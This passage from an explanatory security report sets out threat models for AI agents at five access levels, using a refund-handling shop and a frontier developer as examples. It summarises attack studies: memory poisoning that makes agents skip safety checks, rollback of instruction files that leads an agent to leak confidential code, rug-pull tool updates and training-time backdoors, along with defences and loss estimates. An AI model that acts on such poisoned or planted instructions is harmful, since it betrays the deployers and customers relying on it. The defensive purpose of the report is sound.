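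| Assumption | Reasonable when | Doubtful when |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can't change the settings | The agent has read-only access and few employees can edit them | The agent edits its own settings, or they come from strangers |
| The attacker can't change the memory | Only trusted people write to it | The agent saves notes from conversations, or other tools share the store |
| The attacker can't change the weights | A well-protected developer hosts the model, or the deployer has checked its copy against the original | The deployer downloaded a repackaged copy from an unknown publisher |
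| The attacker can't take the keys | A separate service holds them and makes the calls | The agent can read them |

The assumption about keys fails easily. In a small experiment with no safeguards, Goel's GPT-5.1 agent accessed secrets stored in its environment in all ten runs.

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, give the attacker write access to the memory but not to the prompt or weights. The attacker could be an insider, a compromised plugin or another user of a shared memory store. The researchers wrote false entries that looked like the agent's own records of completed safety checks, and the agent then skipped the checks. Without defences, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time. At the shop, a similar entry might falsely record that an employee had already confirmed a customer's damage claims.

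### When the attacker can rewrite the agent's files

In *ElephantAgent*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker can read and change any unencrypted file outside a protected area of the processor. In one test, an old version of an organisation's instruction file approved an outside company to review code. A newer version barred that company from confidential work and named an internal service instead. The attacker stopped the agent and restored the old version. The user then asked the agent to send confidential code to the currently approved reviewer.

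Without added protection, the agent sent the code to the outside company in all ten trials. With each of five existing defences, it still did so in 7 to 10 out of ten trials. One of these defences, MemLineage, signs every memory entry, but this didn't help because the old version was genuine and its signatures were still valid.

An intruder at the shop could do the same with last year's refund rules, if those were more generous. An employee who read the file would find only sentences the shop had once approved. Checking the file's hash would reveal the change only if the shop compared it with the latest version's hash and stored that hash out of the intruder's reach.

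Jin and colleagues built their defence on this principle. Before each round of planning and action, their system compares the agent's memory and tool descriptions with a record held on separate protected hardware. It blocked every attempt to restore old files, and coding tasks took only 2 to 7% longer. The check doesn't stop malicious text that arrives during ordinary work, such as text in a tool's reply, although the record lets the owner return to a clean version afterwards. The defence also relies on the user to approve only legitimate changes.

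A deployer can assume that the attacker already controls everything the agent does. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) makes this assumption and requires its defence to hold anyway. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* takes a similar approach, stating that "we grant the attacker the agent". A defence that holds under this assumption doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation, so the deployer can change models without losing the protection.

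This is the best starting assumption for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments. It still leaves out some attackers. *The Stochastic Deputy*, for example, assumes the attacker can't forge the login service's signatures. A deployer needs other evidence to estimate how often attacks will happen.

### The shop at all five levels

Suppose the shop rents a hosted model and keeps its keys in the agent's configuration file. The payment provider rejects any single refund above 200 dollars but doesn't limit the daily total. The shop's threat model might look like this.

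| Level | Plausible attacker | What the access permits | Controls that survive | First change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Interface | Dishonest customer, or a stranger who plants text in an email | False claims, or attempts to misdirect the agent | Refund limit, harness rules, filters and logs | Review a random share of small refunds |
| 1: Copied settings | Fraudster or rival | Reading the refund rules and notes about customers | Refund limit, and logs if the attacker uses the chat | Remove the keys and unnecessary notes from the files |
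| 2: Credentials | Thief who searches for exposed keys | Paying refunds, reading orders and emailing customers without the agent | Refund limit and the services' own logs | Add a daily cap and short-lived credentials |
| 3: Write access | Intruder, employee or compromised supplier | Changing how the agent treats every later customer | Refund limit and the developer's safeguards | Make the settings read-only and require a second person's approval |
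| 4: Copied weights | Thief who breaks into the developer | Running the model privately | None that the shop controls | Ask how the developer would tell customers about a theft |

Moving the keys out of the configuration file is one of the most useful changes the shop can make, because it separates level 1 from level 2.

Write access deserves nearly as much attention. The provider would still reject a $5,000 refund, but it wouldn't notice if the altered agent sent customers to a fake delivery website. The shop should trace each tool separately, because a control on payments doesn't limit emails or access to orders.

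The developer should deal with theft of the hosted model, though the shop would have to protect any fine-tuned model it ran itself.

### What stolen refund credentials could cost

A rough calculation can help the shop compare controls. If v is the value of each refund, r the number of refunds per hour and T the number of hours until somebody revokes the credential, the loss is

v × r × T.

Suppose a thief can issue refunds to accounts they control. The following numbers are invented. At 200 dollars per refund, 30 refunds an hour and 48 hours until revocation, the thief takes

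200 × 30 × 48 = 288,000 dollars.

If the credential expires after one hour and the thief can't renew it, the loss falls to 6,000 dollars. If the payment service instead caps refunds at 2,000 dollars a day, the thief gets 4,000 dollars over two days. With both controls, the loss is at most 2,000 dollars, unless the cap resets during that hour.

The cap works well here because it doesn't require anyone to notice the theft. At 30 refunds an hour, the thief reaches the cap after 20 minutes. The shop should check when the cap resets. If it resets at midnight, a 48-hour theft can span three calendar days and cost 6,000 dollars. A cap set too low would block honest refunds on a busy day.

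The result depends heavily on T, which the shop probably doesn't know. To estimate it, an employee could use a test credential from an outside computer, without warning the people who monitor the account, and record how long they take to notice and revoke it. If they take a week instead of two days, the uncapped loss rises to just over a million dollars.

The formula gives the loss if a theft happens, so the shop also needs a rough probability of theft to decide how much to spend on controls. With an invented 5% chance of theft each year, the expected annual loss is 14,400 dollars without controls and 200 dollars with the daily cap. The cap would be worth buying if it costs less than 14,200 dollars a year.

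The formula also leaves out stolen data, employees' time, lost business and harm to other people. A thief with the shop's mail key could send customers false invoices. If 50 customers each paid 100 dollars, they would lose 5,000 dollars, more than the capped refund fraud would cost the shop. So the shop shouldn't put off securing its mail and order database just because the losses from a breach of either are harder to estimate.

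### Choosing changes and testing them

The shop's agent software may not check whether each tool call is allowed. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, each controls which tools an agent can use, but none automatically checks whether a particular call is allowed, given the amount and the recipient. Whoever builds the agent has to add that check.

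A customer service agent needs a refund tool, so the operator can't remove it. The operator can instead restrict each refund, for example by allowing money to return only to the card that paid for the order. Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate, a control of this kind, which rejects any call that doesn't satisfy the operator's rules. It works the same way whether a bad call comes from a planted message or a backdoor in the weights. Like a limit in the harness, it doesn't stop a thief who uses the payment key directly.

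Testing exposed a mistake in an early version of ScopeGate. The program refused amounts above a ceiling but accepted "not a number", a special value that computers don't treat as greater than anything. The corrected version blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an AI attacker that could learn from each refusal. These are fairly small tests by ScopeGate's own author, but the early mistake is a good reason to test even a very simple rule.

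The shop should choose tests that match the access levels. MITRE's project has produced guidance for imitating attacks on AI systems, and Cunningham and Dotter say the first scenarios included prompt injection against company chatbots. The chatbot scenarios cover level 0. For level 2, an employee could try a key from outside the company's network. For level 3, the shop could change a harmless line in the settings and see whether anyone notices.

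A new model can invalidate earlier results. In a comparison of 27 models reported by Mellafe Zuvic, cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted an unauthorised action in 60.3% of attacks on average, compared with 18.9% for the leading models. These are attempts in a test environment, not successful thefts. But if the shop switched to a cheaper model, it could depend much more on the checks outside the model.

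An attacker can also publish a harmless tool, wait for people to adopt it and then release a malicious update. MITRE calls this a rug pull and rates the technique as realized. Companies tend to examine a tool most carefully when they first consider it, so the shop should review updates as well. When Jin and colleagues simulated a rug pull, an unprotected agent leaked the targeted information in five of ten trials. A defence that blocked any change to an approved tool's description prevented every leak.

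### Priorities for a frontier developer

A frontier developer can follow the same procedure, but the worst harm would mostly affect people outside the company. Jailbreaks (level 0) and leaked system prompts (level 1) happen often, and the developer can usually respond to them. A stolen key to an unreleased model (level 2) is more serious, though the developer can revoke it. The developer can't recover stolen weights (level 4), which may help attackers harm people for months.

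Write access (level 3) is also more dangerous here than at the shop. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) includes attackers who can change a model while its developer is training it, such as insiders, suppliers and people who contribute data. A backdoor introduced at that stage could reach every company that uses the model.

Expected loss is much less reliable for weight theft than for refunds. Suppose experts put the annual chance of theft between 0.1% and 1%, and the resulting harm between $100 million and $100 billion. These invented ranges give an expected loss of $100,000 to $1 billion a year, which a developer could use to justify almost any security budget.

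The average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. A 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion has the same expected value as a certain loss of $100 million. A large developer could pay for the smaller loss, but probably couldn't compensate the victims of the larger one. Some harm, such as deaths from a biological weapon, can't be repaired with money.

It makes more sense for the developer to decide which of RAND's attacker classes it must withstand, based on what the model could help a thief do, than to estimate the precise cost of a disaster that has never happened. The developer still has to judge how capable the model is. If the developer's security falls short, it can delay training or deploying the model until the protection is ready.

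These differences lead to nearly opposite priorities. The shop should start with its payment key and settings, where cheap controls can prevent most of the likely losses. The developer should start with the weights and the systems that train them, even if a theft seems unlikely.

### Who should own each risk

A separate company, the host, may run the developer's model for the deployer, or one company may be developer, host and deployer. A sensible rule is to assign each risk to whoever can change the control that matters most for it. In Serpa and colleagues' threat model, for example, the application's owner controls the system prompt and the surrounding software but not the weights, so holding that owner responsible for weight theft at the developer would be unreasonable.

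| Risk | Main owner | What the owner needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of private weights | Developer, and any host that stores a copy | Quick warning of a break-in at the host |
| Altered weights | Whoever stores the copy in use | Signed releases and published hashes from the developer |
| Stolen model key | Deployer | Spending caps, alerts and fast revocation from the host |
| Stolen tool key | Deployer | Limits on each key from the service that accepts it |
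| Altered settings or memory | Deployer, or the host if it manages the files | Logs of every change |
| Jailbreaks that yield dangerous help | Developer | Reports of misuse from hosts and deployers |

The owner of a risk may be unable to control it. When METR lost its model key, it couldn't set a spending limit, so only the provider had the most useful control. Providers should offer spending limits, and deployers should turn them on. If a provider doesn't offer them, the contract should make it bear at least part of the cost.

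When a developer shares a restricted model with outside companies, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, only the developer can change the model, monitor all its users and withdraw access. It should therefore keep overall responsibility, while each partner should be responsible for the credentials it holds.

Customers and the wider public are in a weaker position, because a theft can harm them even though they have no say in the controls. The shop's customers gave their addresses to the shop, so if its host leaks them, the shop should tell the customers and help them, then recover its costs from the host. People harmed by a stolen frontier model would usually have no contract with anyone involved. A developer saves money by protecting its weights less, while outsiders bear much of the added risk, so private contracts can't settle how much protection is enough, and governments have to set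 the minimum.
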